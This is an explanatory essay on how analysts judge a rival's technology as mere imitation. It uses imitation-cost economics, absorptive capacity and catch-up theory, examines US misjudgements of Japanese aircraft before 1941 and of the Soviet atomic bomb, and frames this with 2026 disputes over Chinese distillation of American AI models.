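# Judging a Rival's Technology as Mere Imitation: The Track Record and Its Use in Forecasting AI

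## What it means to call a rival's technology a copy

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American AI models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that American developers use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

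When a country or company that has been behind produces something resembling the leader's product, people on the leading side often call it a copy. Some go on to infer that the rival will stay behind because it copies. That inference is the imitation judgement, and it is much older than AI. People have made versions of it about Japanese aircraft before 1941, Soviet bombers and computers, Japanese cars and chips, and lately Chinese factories and language models. Governments and firms plan around it. For example, an air force that expects a ten-year lead orders different aircraft from one that expects a two-year lead.

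Calling a rival's technology a copy combines two claims. The origin claim is that the rival took a particular product or skill from the leader. The ceiling claim is that the rival cannot match or pass the leader by its own work. Drawings, parts and documents can settle the origin claim, because it concerns the past. The ceiling claim is a forecast, and it has to be judged from other evidence, such as the rival's engineers, laboratories and money, and what it does after the first copy.

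In a hypothetical example, a pump maker called Birch buys a pump from its rival, Alder, in 2001, takes it apart and sells a near-duplicate. To make the duplicate work, Birch has to train machinists and build a test rig, and on the rig its engineers notice that Alder's shaft seal fails at high pressure. They try other materials. By 2006 a Birch pump runs for 9,000 hours between repairs, compared with 6,000 for an Alder pump. Someone who said in 2001 that Birch had copied Alder would have been right, but wrong to conclude that Birch would therefore never build a better pump.

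Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has made both claims about Chinese AI. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he accused China of copying American models and then argued that the copied abilities may not last as methods of detecting distillation improve. The accusation is an origin claim. The argument about durability is a ceiling claim that depends on American companies being able to stop the distillation of their models.

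### What copying costs and how long it takes

Whether a copier can catch up depends partly on how hard copying is. To measure this, the economists Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, asked firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries how much it would cost and how long it would take to legally imitate each of 48 new products. They counted every cost up to launch, including applied research, prototypes or pilot plants, factory equipment, marketing and inventing around any patent that stood in the way. They measured time from the start of the imitator's applied research to the day its version went on sale.

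In *R&D and Innovation*, Mansfield (1984) summarises findings that imitation cost, on average, about 65 per cent of what the original had cost and took about 70 per cent of the time. The share of the original cost spent on research explained much of the variation in these figures, as did drug regulation. For 23 of 33 products, firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by less than 20 per cent; for six, they estimated that it at least doubled the cost. Competitors imitated about 60 per cent of the patented products within four years.

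Imitating a product costs, on average, two-thirds as much as developing the original, and some products cost more to imitate. Scherer (2015) notes that a firm imitating a new airliner may have to spend as much and take as long as the first firm did. But sometimes a rival needs to know little more than that something works. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

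If copying takes 70 per cent as long as the original development, a rival can work faster than the leader and still never catch up. Suppose the leader spends ten years developing each generation of a machine and launches a new one every ten years. A rival that starts copying each generation on launch day has its version ready seven years later. Its lag (the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the rival reaching it) stays at seven years.

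The lag is *d* + 0.7*T*, where *T* is the leader's development time and *d* is the delay between the leader's launch and the start of the copying. The delay is usually above zero because, as Scherer points out, imitators need time to see that an innovation is worth having. If it exceeds 0.3*T*, which is three years here, the copy arrives after the leader's next generation. Espionage can make *d* negative. For example, drawings stolen four years before launch cut the lag from seven years to three.

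A rival that only copies does not pass the leader, so the imitation judgement would be a good rule if rivals did nothing else. But the formula leaves out money. The copy cost 65 and the original cost 100, so a rival with the leader's budget has 35 left from each generation, which it may spend on its own work.

The firms Mansfield studied were imitating lawful commercial products within one country, mostly ones an engineer could buy and take apart. A state copying a secret weapon faces different obstacles and has different means, so the two-thirds figure is only a starting point for the historical cases.

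### What a copier has to know already

Whether the spare 35 produces anything depends on what the rival knows and what it learned while copying. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. The idea applies to any organisation, since each needs some skill and research of its own before it can use knowledge made by others. Firms build this capacity largely as a by-product of their own research and manufacturing. They cannot easily buy it, because a newly hired expert does not yet know how the firm works or what it needs.

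Part of the argument comes from psychology. In one study that Cohen and Levinthal cite, almost all the students learning to program wrote new programs by analogy with examples, a form of imitation, and how well they did depended on how well they understood why the examples worked. Cohen and Levinthal also argue that the abilities to learn what others know and to solve new problems develop so similarly that there is little reason to separate them.

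If they are right, the origin claim can count against the ceiling claim, because a rival that has copied something difficult has shown much of the skill it would need to invent something. How much skill it has shown depends on how difficult the copying was. Cohen and Levinthal allow for an extreme case in which outsiders can use a piece of knowledge without any specialised expertise, so a firm's own research adds nothing to its ability to absorb that knowledge. A rival that assembles a purchased kit has shown very little skill, while one that works out from a fragment how to make an alloy has shown a good deal, and an analyst who classes both as "copying" loses that information.

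The support for this is indirect. The step from students to companies is an analogy, and the paper tested statistically whether firms' research spending responds to how much there is to learn and how hard it is to learn. It did not follow copying firms over time to see which became inventors.

The same theory explains why some copiers stall. Absorptive capacity accumulates, so a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". The firm no longer understands the field well enough to notice which developments matter, so it sees no reason to invest, and returning becomes more expensive every year. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes (2004) model a similar mechanism for whole countries. In their model, a country's entrepreneurs need a minimum level of skill to do modern research, and that minimum depends on how advanced the world's technology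 is. A country can therefore lose the ability to do modern research because the minimum rose, even if its own skills did not decline. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that had trained a model on OpenAI's answers raised a similar worry about AI, warning that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

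### The advantages of coming late

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the economic historian Gerschenkron (1962) thought it misleading to see the follower as a slower or poorer version of the leader. He considered Marx's dictum that the advanced industrial country shows the less developed one its own future a half-truth. In a number of important cases, he wrote, industrialisation in a backward country, once it got going, differed considerably from the leader's, including in its speed.

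His explanation was that a late country finds substitutes for things it lacks but the leader had when it industrialised, such as capital, skilled workers and experienced entrepreneurs. In Germany, large banks supplied the capital. In Russia, which was further behind, the state did more of the work directly. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, condenses the theory into four hypotheses. One is that the more backward the country, the more it depends on borrowed advanced technology, along with larger plants and more capital-intensive methods. On this account, borrowing is part of how a late country achieves its spurt of growth, so analysts who see borrowing and predict slow growth draw the opposite of the right conclusion. Analysts who expect the rival to retrace the leader's steps at the leader's pace are also mirror imaging, which means assuming that a rival thinks, builds and fights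 as their own side does.

Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, gave a simple explanation of why followers can catch up quickly. A leader that replaces a 20-year-old machine with the best new one gains 20 years of technical progress. A follower's 20-year-old machine may have been 15 years out of date when it was installed, so the same purchase gains the follower 35 years. The follower's advantage is therefore largest when it is far behind, and it shrinks as the gap closes. In this simple form, the theory predicts that a follower gains quickly, then slows down and ends up near the leader without passing it.

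Abramovitz added that a country can exploit the backlog only if it has "social capability", meaning roughly education plus institutions able to organise and finance large enterprises, though he admitted that "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it". Catching up can strengthen this capability, and where it does, followers may overtake even a leader that is still progressing. Productivity leadership changed hands once in the period he studied, when the United States took it from Britain towards the end of the nineteenth century.

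Abramovitz's evidence covers 16 industrial countries from 1870 to 1979 and only partly fits the theory. The countries with the lowest productivity in 1870 grew fastest afterwards (a rank correlation of −0.97), and the productivity spread among the 15 followers shrank by more than two-thirds. But on average the followers made no net gain on the United States over the whole period, which he attributed largely to American advantages in scale and natural resources. He also called his sample biased, since it contained only countries that had succeeded in industrialising. Fishlow makes the same criticism of Gerschenkron, whose theory gives little room to the many countries that tried and failed.

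In the economists' account, a copier has a good chance of closing much of the gap and a real chance of stalling, and whether it passes the leader depends on what it can do by itself. Epoch AI, a research group, makes the same distinction for AI companies with less computing power than the leaders. Replicating the leaders' methods and training on their outputs mainly help such companies catch up. Only their own innovation could put them ahead, although catching up makes that easier.

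### Scoring a judgement

Theory does not predict which of these paths a particular rival will take, but the historical record can at least show how well people guessed, if every guess is scored the same way. Each score needs five entries: who made the judgement and when, what they predicted, what happened, how large the error was (in years or units) and in which direction, and what the judgement was based on.

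An underestimate is a judgement that put the rival's capability lower, or its arrival later, than it proved to be. An overcorrection is an overestimate made after an earlier underestimate came to light. Some judgements, such as "they can only copy", name neither a date nor a quantity, so for these we record the direction of the error but not its size.

The last entry matters most because analysts can misjudge a rival for reasons unrelated to copying. They may think it lacks a raw material, fail to find its hidden factories, or assume it thinks as they do (mirror imaging). Such errors are not evidence about whether copying was a good reason to expect a lag.

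In an invented case, Arden puts a homing torpedo into service in 1958. Until then, its rival Brack has built only a duplicate of an older Arden torpedo. Brack's own homing torpedo enters service in 1966, and by 1970 Brack has 150 of them.

| Who and when | What the judgement rested on | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden's naval staff, 1960 | Brack's designers only reproduce foreign weapons | No homing torpedo before 1972 | In service in 1966 | Underestimate, 6 years |
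| Arden's trade ministry, 1960 | Brack has too little silver for the batteries | No homing torpedo before 1972 | In service in 1966 | Underestimate, 6 years |
| Arden's naval staff, 1967 | Alarm at the 1966 torpedo | 400 in service by 1970 | 150 in service | Overcorrection, 250 torpedoes |

The naval staff and the trade ministry both expected a lag of at least 14 years, but the actual lag was 8 years. Only the naval staff's error counts against the imitation judgement, though the staff was right that Brack had copied the older torpedo. The 1967 forecast belongs on the sheet because it came from the same office, which had learned that Brack was better than it had thought but had no new way to tell how much better.

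Famous surprises are easy to find because they set off inquiries, and historians later dig out the memos that got them wrong. When an analyst dismisses a rival and the rival does stay behind, nobody holds an inquiry or looks for the memo. The eight historical cases include some in which the rival did stay behind, but they are not a random sample of the times somebody said a rival could only copy.

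## Japanese military aircraft, 1920 to 1941

In the early 1920s Japan copied foreign military aircraft. In 1919 the navy's air service had 32 aeroplanes, all of them foreign, and Japanese aviation was about six years behind the West in technology, industry and tactics. By 1937 Japanese firms were designing their own bombers and fighters, and the best of these matched or beat their foreign contemporaries. American intelligence officers described the copying accurately but did not notice that it had stopped.

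In *Blinded by the Rising Sun* (2016), Justin Pyke traced this failure through hundreds of American reports. Many came from attachés, officers posted to the Tokyo embassy to collect military information. Few of them knew much about aviation. The US Army never sent an air specialist, so an infantry or artillery officer watched the Japanese army and navy air services. The US Navy eventually added an assistant attaché for air.

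### Open factories

Japan learned naval aviation largely from a British training mission under Captain Sempill. The British agreed to help on the assumption that the Japanese could copy foreign equipment but not improve on it. The mission taught the Japanese the most advanced aerial tactics of the day and showed them the newest aviation technology except for aircraft carriers.

The Americans learned about Japan's military aviation mostly by asking. The naval attaché sent the Navy Ministry questions about aircraft and air stations, and officials answered in full. When he asked how many reserve airmen the navy had, they replied that the number was difficult to express in figures, and a Japanese officer he visited explained that there were none. Americans could tour factories just as easily, and workmen and designers talked freely to visitors.

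Copying made Japan's aircraft easy to monitor. Those built under a French or British licence had known performance, and the foreign engineers who helped to build them shared what they knew after returning home. One of them, the German designer Rohrbach, gave American naval intelligence extensive details of the aircraft and engines that Japan hoped to produce.

The resulting reports were harsh, and Pyke thinks they were right. After touring the factories in 1925, the naval attaché concluded that Japan had produced no aircraft or engine of its own "of any value whatsoever". An American military summary of June 1927 put Japan three years behind the leading powers in engines and airframes because it imitated them. Its author wrote that, on current trends, Japan would not be able to compete with them for 20 years. He also admitted that he could not tell French-built aircraft from Japanese-built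 ones by looking at them.

The 20-year forecast fits poorly with the earlier record, in which the lag shrank from six years around 1920 to three by 1927. These two figures are rough and come from different sources, so they are weak evidence of a trend, but a straight line through them reaches zero in about 1934, thirteen years earlier than forecast.

### Closing doors

American visits to the naval air station at Tateyama show how Americans lost access. In December 1930, four months after the station opened, the officer who led the tour talked openly, even about his low opinion of the enlisted men. In 1932 the escort stuck to small talk. In 1933 the Americans got into one hangar, and a reader of their report underlined the number "one". In 1935, however, an officer mentioned that the station was enlarging its hangars for a new type of much larger bomber. In 1936 the two escorts had been there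 for less than a month, spoke no English and said they knew almost nothing about aviation.

Visiting engineers met the same treatment. Philip Lucas, a test pilot for the British firm Hawker, had an interpreter who slept in the adjoining room. He waited a week on an air base before he could enter the Nakajima aircraft factory, and suspected that his hosts used the time to move things out of sight. A Mr Burgoine of the Bristol company had worked with Nakajima in 1927. When he returned in 1935, old friends could no longer visit him socially.

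In the same years Japanese designers stopped depending on foreign ones. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 kept Japan's fleet smaller than those of Britain and the United States, and the navy turned to aircraft to make up the difference. The air services issued specifications, and firms competed with prototypes. The losing firm then built the winner's design under licence and learned its techniques. The results included the G3M, a twin-engined naval bomber, and the A5M, which Pyke considers the best carrier fighter in the world at the time. By July 1937, when Japan went to war with China, its industry could design and build aircraft without foreign help.

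D. Streshnevsky, a Soviet analyst, foresaw Japan's progress in a 1934 book on its air services, and the American naval attaché's office filed a translation in 1936. He pointed out that Japan had stopped importing aircraft in bulk in 1931 and engines in late 1932, which was directly relevant to whether it still needed foreign designs to copy. He also overstated how far Japan had come, rating its light bombers as no worse than Europe's when the navy's new dive bomber was still a modified German Heinkel. Pyke suggests that a Soviet analyst was readier to recognize Japan's progress because the Soviet Union feared Japan more, and trusted its own air power less, than Britain or the United States did.

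Most Western visitors kept to the older view that the Japanese were copyists. A Mr Parker, also of Bristol, called them "notorious copyists" and gave the sensible explanation that the heads of firms did not trust their designers and preferred to copy what already worked. Pyke thinks this may have been true until the early 1930s but was ceasing to be true when Parker said it.

The judgement that Japan copied foreign aircraft was once true, and while it was, Western observers could check it whenever they toured a factory or talked to one of Japan's foreign suppliers. Once Japan designed its own aircraft, the suppliers no longer knew what it was building, and at about the same time the Japanese authorities were shutting visitors out. Observers therefore lost their sources of information just as the judgement was becoming false. Attachés relied instead on press releases and Western aviation magazines,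 whose writers were still repeating what people had learned in the 1920s. A reader in Washington would have seen hundreds of reports that agreed with one another, but few of them contained a new observation.

### New aircraft, old belief

According to an American naval report from August 1939, Japan had a "total lack" of adequate facilities for designing and testing aircraft, and no successful Japanese design was in military or commercial use. Three Japanese designs, the G3M, the A5M and the B5N carrier attack aircraft, were in service by then.

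The G3M appeared over China in 1937, and the Americans immediately took it for a copy of the German Junkers Ju 86. In July 1939 the naval attaché and both his assistants inspected one for an hour at Haneda airport. They thought it modern and well built, but decided that it was a copy of a Heinkel with Junkers ailerons. They also missed that it could carry torpedoes. The G3M was a Japanese design, which Pyke rates above the Ju 86 in every way. The Americans had identified it as a copy of two different aircraft, and that inconsistency could have led them to question whether it was a copy at all.

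The Americans had good data on the B5N. In July 1939 the assistant attaché for air photographed three over Yokohama and estimated their performance accurately, except that he underestimated their speed. That autumn he inspected one for an hour from 50 feet away. In 1940 the military attaché in Chungking sent home test results for a later model that the Chinese had captured intact. Nobody who wrote or read these reports remarked that Japan had designed the aircraft by itself, though Pyke calls it by far the best of its kind until mid-1942.

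One report did conclude that Japan no longer needed foreign supplies to build aircraft. American officers wrote it after the Chinese tested an A5M that had come down over Nanchang in February 1938. The officers were surprised to find that the airframe, engine and instruments all came from Japanese factories, and that Japanese engineers had designed many of the parts. Most later reports still treated Japanese aircraft as copies of foreign ones. The new Zero fighter had one engine, but in November 1940 the naval attaché passed on a description of it with two, one pulling and one pushing, and traced it to a Dutch Fokker design.

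The Japanese navy set the requirements for the Zero in 1937, asking for twice the range of any other fighter. In January 1941 the Japanese let the American assistant naval attaché sit in the cockpit of one at an exhibition. He reported its weight and engine power, and some of his readers accused him of understating the weight and overstating the speed. American engineers could not understand why anyone would build so light a fighter, since they would not have done so themselves, which is an example of mirror imaging. Japan had trouble making powerful engines, so the designer, Horikoshi Jiro, saved weight by leaving out armour for the pilot and self-sealing fuel tanks.

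A captured bomber pilot told the Chinese that the Zero was meant to dive on an enemy, climb away and dive again, and not to get into long aerobatic fights. He was describing a tactic similar to American fighter doctrine, but the Americans took it as a description of what the aircraft could do. This mistake had nothing to do with the idea that Japan copied foreign designs. In July 1941 Major Ronald Boone wrote that the Zero had a large turning circle. It was in fact exceptionally agile at low speed, and its early pilots complained only that it was less agile than the A5M.

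### The wreck at Fort Kamehameha

On 7 December 1941 a Zero from the carrier *Akagi* crashed at Fort Kamehameha, next to Pearl Harbor, and specialists had a week to study the pieces in a hangar at Hickam Field. According to David Aiken's reconstruction for HistoryNet, an early memo described the airframe as a good copy of an American Vultee built for export in 1936, and the engine as a 650-horsepower copy of a Pratt & Whitney. A warrant officer suggested that North American Aviation might be able to supply the design. The memo's author was also nearly certain that the aircraft had no gear for landing on a carrier, although Colonel Raley, who ran the investigation, had seen the arresting hook.

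The engine specialists raised the horsepower estimate to between 850 and 900. They believed almost every part was copied, tracing the nose to Farman or Wright, the impeller to General Electric, and the valve mechanism to Pratt & Whitney. They had little evidence beyond resemblance, because souvenir hunters had taken the maker's plates, including the one that gave the horsepower.

Some of the Zero's resemblances to other designs were real. Its propeller's internal parts even had the numbers listed in the American parts catalogue. A wartime writer for *Time* explained that the American firm Hamilton Standard had sold its propeller plans to Japan outright, and that Pratt & Whitney and Wright had licensed engines there. The claim of foreign origin was therefore right about the propeller but wrong about the whole aircraft, because nobody had sold Japan a fighter with the Zero's combination of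 low weight and long range. The *Time* writer still called the Zero a hodgepodge, though he also quoted a Wright engineer who thought its designers had done "a very ingenious job".

American pilots learned about the Zero faster than the examiners did, and adapted their tactics after their first fights with it. In 1942 the Americans salvaged a nearly complete Zero from the Aleutian Islands. According to the U.S. Navy, it was fit to fly on 20 September and made 24 test flights. Frederick Trapnell, who was assigned to the project, said the test results matched the information already gathered from interviews with pilots.

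Allied opinion also overcorrected. Aiken thinks myths about the Zero frightened Allied pilots unduly in early 1942. Pyke writes that after Pearl Harbor military opinion swung far in the other direction, and that until recently many histories treated the Japanese of those months as nearly superhuman. Neither gives figures, so only the direction of the error is clear.

### The forecast that held

The officers who misjudged Japan's aircraft were right about its aircraft industry. In 1936 Lieutenant Colonel William Crane, the military attaché, wrote that Japan would run short of aircraft and pilots in a war. He reported that its factories already lacked skilled workers and that an enemy could easily cut off their raw materials. Pilot reserves barely met peacetime needs, he wrote, so Japan would have to shorten training and send beginners into combat.

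The Japanese army had planned to train 1,700 pilots a year, but its schools were producing only 750 when the Pacific War began. The J2M, a Japanese naval interceptor, first flew nearly three months before the prototype of the American Hellcat, but six months after the first production Hellcat was finished, the Japanese navy had received only 14 J2Ms. From 1942 to 1945 the United States built 23,505 Hellcats and Corsairs, while Japan built 9,793 of its newer fighters for its army and navy combined. An account published by the Hoover Institution lists weak industry among the main reasons Japan's naval air power collapsed, along with the navy's failure to foresee the kind of air war it would fight and its poor decisions during that war.

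Copying a foreign engine in quantity could be harder for Japan than designing a competitive fighter. The Ki-61, an army fighter, used a German engine made in Japan under licence. The engine was reliable in German service, but the Japanese-made version kept failing because the factories lacked the precision tools and skilled workers to make it well.

The industrial forecasts drew on budgets debated in the Japanese parliament, imports of oil and metals, and the origin of the factories' machine tools, most of which were American. This information is hard to hide, and the reports on industry stayed accurate after 1937. The forecasts did not depend on whether Japan copied foreign technology, although authors often mixed the two subjects. In July 1937 one author called the expansion of Japan's aircraft industry "relatively sound" and then predicted that it would fail unless Japan acquired foreign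 staff, materials and ideas wholesale. He had good evidence about labour and tools but none for his claim about ideas.

| Who and when | What the judgement rested on | Prediction or claim | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British officials, early 1920s | Belief that the Japanese could only copy | Japan will not improve on foreign equipment | Its own designs roughly equal to the West's by the late 1930s | Underestimate, no date given |
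| Author of a US military summary, 1927 | Foreign designs, imported expertise, current trends | Japan cannot compete for 20 years | Aircraft roughly equal by the late 1930s | Underestimate of about 10 years on aircraft |
| Crane, 1936 | Supply of pilots, workers and raw materials | Japan cannot sustain a long air war | Pilots and production both fell short | None |
| Author of a US naval report, 1939 | Belief that Japan lacked design talent | No successful Japanese design in use | At least three in service | Underestimate, already out of date |
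| Boone, 1941 | Chinese reports and descriptions of the Zero | The Zero has a large turning circle | Exceptionally agile at low speed | Underestimate, unrelated to copying |

The 1927 forecast is the hardest to score. Its author was thinking of pilots and organisation as well as equipment, and if "compete" means fighting a long war, Japan still could not compete in 1945.

Pyke and the historian Greg Kennedy both think that the judgement of Japanese industry mattered more than the errors about aircraft. Kennedy argues that anyone who takes Japan's early successes as proof of effective air power has misunderstood "the core attributes of air power", which include replacing losses month after month. The United States planned for a long war and won it. Pyke adds that most of the damage at Pearl Harbor was due to surprise, and that perfect knowledge of Japanese aircraft would have done little to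 protect a fleet at anchor. But he disputes Kennedy's claim that Japan could no longer design competitive aircraft from 1942, citing several that could match the best American types, including the J2M.

This ranking of the errors makes sense for a country that could lose for months and still win the war, but less sense for the American pilots in the Philippines who fought the Zero without having heard, or believed, reports of what it could do.

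Douglas Ford's *Realistic Caution and Ambivalent Optimism* shows how a correct forecast also misled American officials. They reasoned that Japan stood to lose more than it could gain from a war, and assumed that its leaders saw this too. In December 1940 the Secretaries of State, War and Navy thought Japan would more probably pursue its aims without war. Ford blames the misjudgment more on Japan's lack of a firm plan for war until the autumn of 1941, which left little to discover.

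### Racism, secrecy or habit

For decades historians mostly blamed racism for the West's underestimation of Japanese air power. John Dower, in *War without Mercy* (1986), described Western intelligence on Japan as "prejudice masqueraded as fact", and there were many examples of such prejudice. In 1939 Fletcher Pratt, a popular military writer, wrote that defects of the inner ear and poor eyesight kept the Japanese from flying well. A. R. Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor*, an essay for the CIA, recalled a widely believed tale that British intelligence had let Japan steal faulty blueprints for warships, which then capsized at launch. Northridge, who had lived in China under Japanese occupation, thought that what foreign observers saw of the Japanese forces there contradicted the stereotype of a people who could only imitate. That stereotype survived the war and was later applied to Japanese cars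 and electronics.

John Ferris began the move away from Dower's view by treating racism as one influence among several. He noted that many Western assessments of the Japanese army were strikingly accurate, while those of the high-technology branches were too low. Simple contempt should have lowered both sets of assessments. Thomas Mahnken's *Uncovering Ways of War* (2002), a study of how American intelligence followed foreign military innovation between the wars, gives weight to mirror imaging, Japanese secrecy and the speed of technical change. Pyke makes secrecy the root cause, arguing that observers who lacked facts fell back on preconceptions and national stereotypes.

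American reports from 1922 were much better than those from 1938, which is Pyke's best evidence that racism did not decide their quality. By comparison, the Japanese navy was never as open as the air services had been in the 1920s, and American reports on it were mediocre throughout. Pyke also found that report writers in the 1920s usually gave reasons for their conclusions, such as pilots who could not hold formation. Replying to a reader's comment, he estimated that perhaps a dozen of the hundreds of reports he read contained something that could pass for racism. He also quoted Kennedy's point that British and American officers wrote about Germans, Italians and Russians in similar stereotypes.

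The timing argument is weaker than it looks, because in the 1920s an attaché who thought the Japanese incapable of invention would have reported that they copied, and so would one who had simply looked at the aircraft. Their reports would differ only once Japan began designing its own aircraft. The historian James Pugh, who commented on Pyke's article, asked whether an absence of racial language shows an absence of racial thinking, and Pyke conceded that implicit racism is difficult to detect.

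Secrecy doesn't easily explain why the Americans misjudged Japanese aircraft when they had the evidence. They spent an hour with a G3M, held test results for the B5N, and had Streshnevsky's figures on imports in their own files from 1936. At Hickam Field they had most of a Zero in a hangar and could examine it without a Japanese escort, yet they still tried to identify the American company they assumed had designed it.

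## The Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1945 to 1955

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. An American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive dust on its filters on 3 September, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. Three days before the announcement, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb (Burr 2009).

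American officers had been able to tour Japanese factories in the 1920s, but they had no agents in the Soviet Union. The Americans with the most first-hand knowledge of Soviet nuclear physics were physicists who had studied and worked with Soviet colleagues before the war.

### Forecasts of the first test

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Vannevar Bush directed American wartime research, with James Conant as a senior colleague. The Franck committee was a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago. The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) became the CIA's analytical branch.

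Most of the forecasts by Groves and the scientists come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013). Bush and Conant's forecast comes from a history published by the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. The intelligence dates come from the CIA's 1948 memorandum to Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, and from documents quoted in Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). Where a forecaster gave a number of years, the table counts from the date of the forecast.

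| Who and when | What the forecast rested on | First Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | Science open to any advanced country | 1947–48 | 1 to 2 years too early |
| Franck committee, June 1945 | Skill of Soviet physicists | 1948–49 at the latest | Up to 1 year too early |
| Groves, September 1945 | Soviet industry | 1952–55 | 3 to 6 years too late |
| Leo Szilard, physicist, October 1945 | Skill of Soviet physicists | 1951 | 2 years too late |
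| Irving Langmuir, chemist, November 1945 | Skill of Soviet scientists | 1948 | 1 year too early |
| Groves, November 1945 | Soviet industry, engineers and scientists | 1960–65 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists, 1946 | Incentives, talent, industry, uranium | 1951 | 2 years too late |
| ORE, October 1946 | American experience, Soviet capacity | 1950–53 | Up to 4 years too late |
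| CIA, July 1948, repeated August 1949 | Uranium, American experience | Earliest mid-1950 | 10 months too late |
| The same | The same | Most probable mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years too late |

The scientists in the table were off by at most two years, some too early and some too late. Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory, did worse. He said in 1948 that the Soviets would need at least four more years and that he would not be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970.

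Gordin points out that people with more access to secret information tended to forecast a longer wait. Groves, who had the most access, knew for instance that a trust he controlled had secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. But Gordin does not think the physicists had understood the problem better. Soviet scientists worked out the physics quickly and were held up by the obstacles Groves had named, such as scarce uranium and ruined industry. Groves had not accounted for Stalin's willingness to deprive the civilian economy of resources for one project.

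Forecasters also meant different things by "having the bomb". In *Modern Arms and Free Men* (1949), Bush wrote that it would be "some years, perhaps quite a few" before two hostile powers faced each other over great piles of bombs. His forecast was about stockpiles, and it was right, since the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951. But readers could easily have taken it as reassurance about how long the American monopoly would last.

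### Doubts about industry and science

Groves took advice on Soviet industry from the firms that had built his plants. In May 1945 a manager at DuPont, which had once built an ammonia plant in Moscow, told him that Soviet mechanics were so poor that they let machinery "pound itself to death". On 1 June executives from four companies gave their views to the committee advising on the bomb. DuPont's president thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the one at Hanford in Washington state, even if they had the basic plans. The vice-president of Union Carbide thought they would need ten years to build a plant for separating uranium by gas diffusion, or three if spies had supplied all the necessary information.

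According to Houghton, these answers made Groves more confident that the Soviets needed over a decade. Yet most of the answers were under ten years, and some plants could be built at the same time as others. In June 1948 Groves wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not build a bomb within ten years even if the United States had sent them the complete blueprints in 1945. This goes further than judging a rival to be a mere imitator, because Groves doubted that the Soviet Union had the absorptive capacity even to copy.

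He had some reason to. The Manhattan Project took about three and a half years. The Soviet Union began work on the physics during the war and needed four more years after the war ended. So copying the bomb took longer than inventing it, whereas the firms Mansfield studied copied a product in about 70 per cent of the original time.

The Moscow ammonia plant was good evidence about ordinary Soviet factories, but a state can give one project its best engineers and first claim on other resources. Hanson Baldwin, the military editor of the *New York Times*, recognized this possibility in 1947, but wrote that the Soviets could concentrate on the bomb only if they were to "neglect dangerously other major developments", and thought they were unlikely to match the American effort even then. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, calls Groves's error mirror imaging, because Groves assumed that the Soviets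 would go about the work as the Americans had.

Some Americans also doubted Soviet science itself. The physicist Herbert York remembered a joke that the Soviets could not smuggle an atomic bomb into America in a suitcase because they had not yet invented the suitcase. Bush argued more seriously that a dictatorship punishes independent thought and so is poorly suited to "pioneering fields". He could point to Nazi Germany, which had failed to build a bomb. American scientists could point to Soviet biology, where the botanist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded the leadership to reject genetics and the country's leading geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, had died in prison.

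American writers were right about Lysenko but wrong to assume that atomic physics was in a similar state. Igor Kurchatov, who led the scientific work on the Soviet bomb, built Europe's first cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, in 1934. Georgy Flerov discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause. The Franck committee, which knew this community, told the Secretary of War in June 1945 that Soviet scientists could retrace the American steps within a few years.

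### Uranium and the missing starting date

CIA analysts gave more weight to the Soviet supply of uranium ore than to Soviet talent. American ore could contain 50 per cent uranium or more, while the Soviets often had to use ore with 1 or 2 per cent. The analysts estimated Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys and concluded that the shortage cancelled out whatever the Soviets might have gained from captured German scientists or from spying. The British Joint Intelligence Committee reasoned similarly and expected a Soviet bomb by January 1951.

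Better evidence reached the CIA from Bitterfeld in the Soviet zone of Germany. A chemical engineer there reported that his plant was making large amounts of very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from its ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Shipping papers showed that rail cars were carrying the calcium to a uranium works near Moscow, and wartime aerial photographs supported the production figures.

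Analysts calculated from the calcium that the Soviets might be producing 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 ORE rejected this estimate because the known reserves could not support that rate. Its analysts assumed instead that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one Manhattan Project scientists had started in Chicago in December 1942. In what they called the worst case, the Soviets would move as fast from that point as the Americans had and would have a bomb in January 1950.

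American experience would have predicted the Soviet timetable very well with the right starting date, though Steury thinks it was a poor guide. The Americans took 957 days from starting the Chicago reactor to their first test. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, and 957 days later was 8 August 1949, three weeks before the Soviet test. The closeness of the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the main fault in ORE's worst case was not knowing that the reactor was already running.

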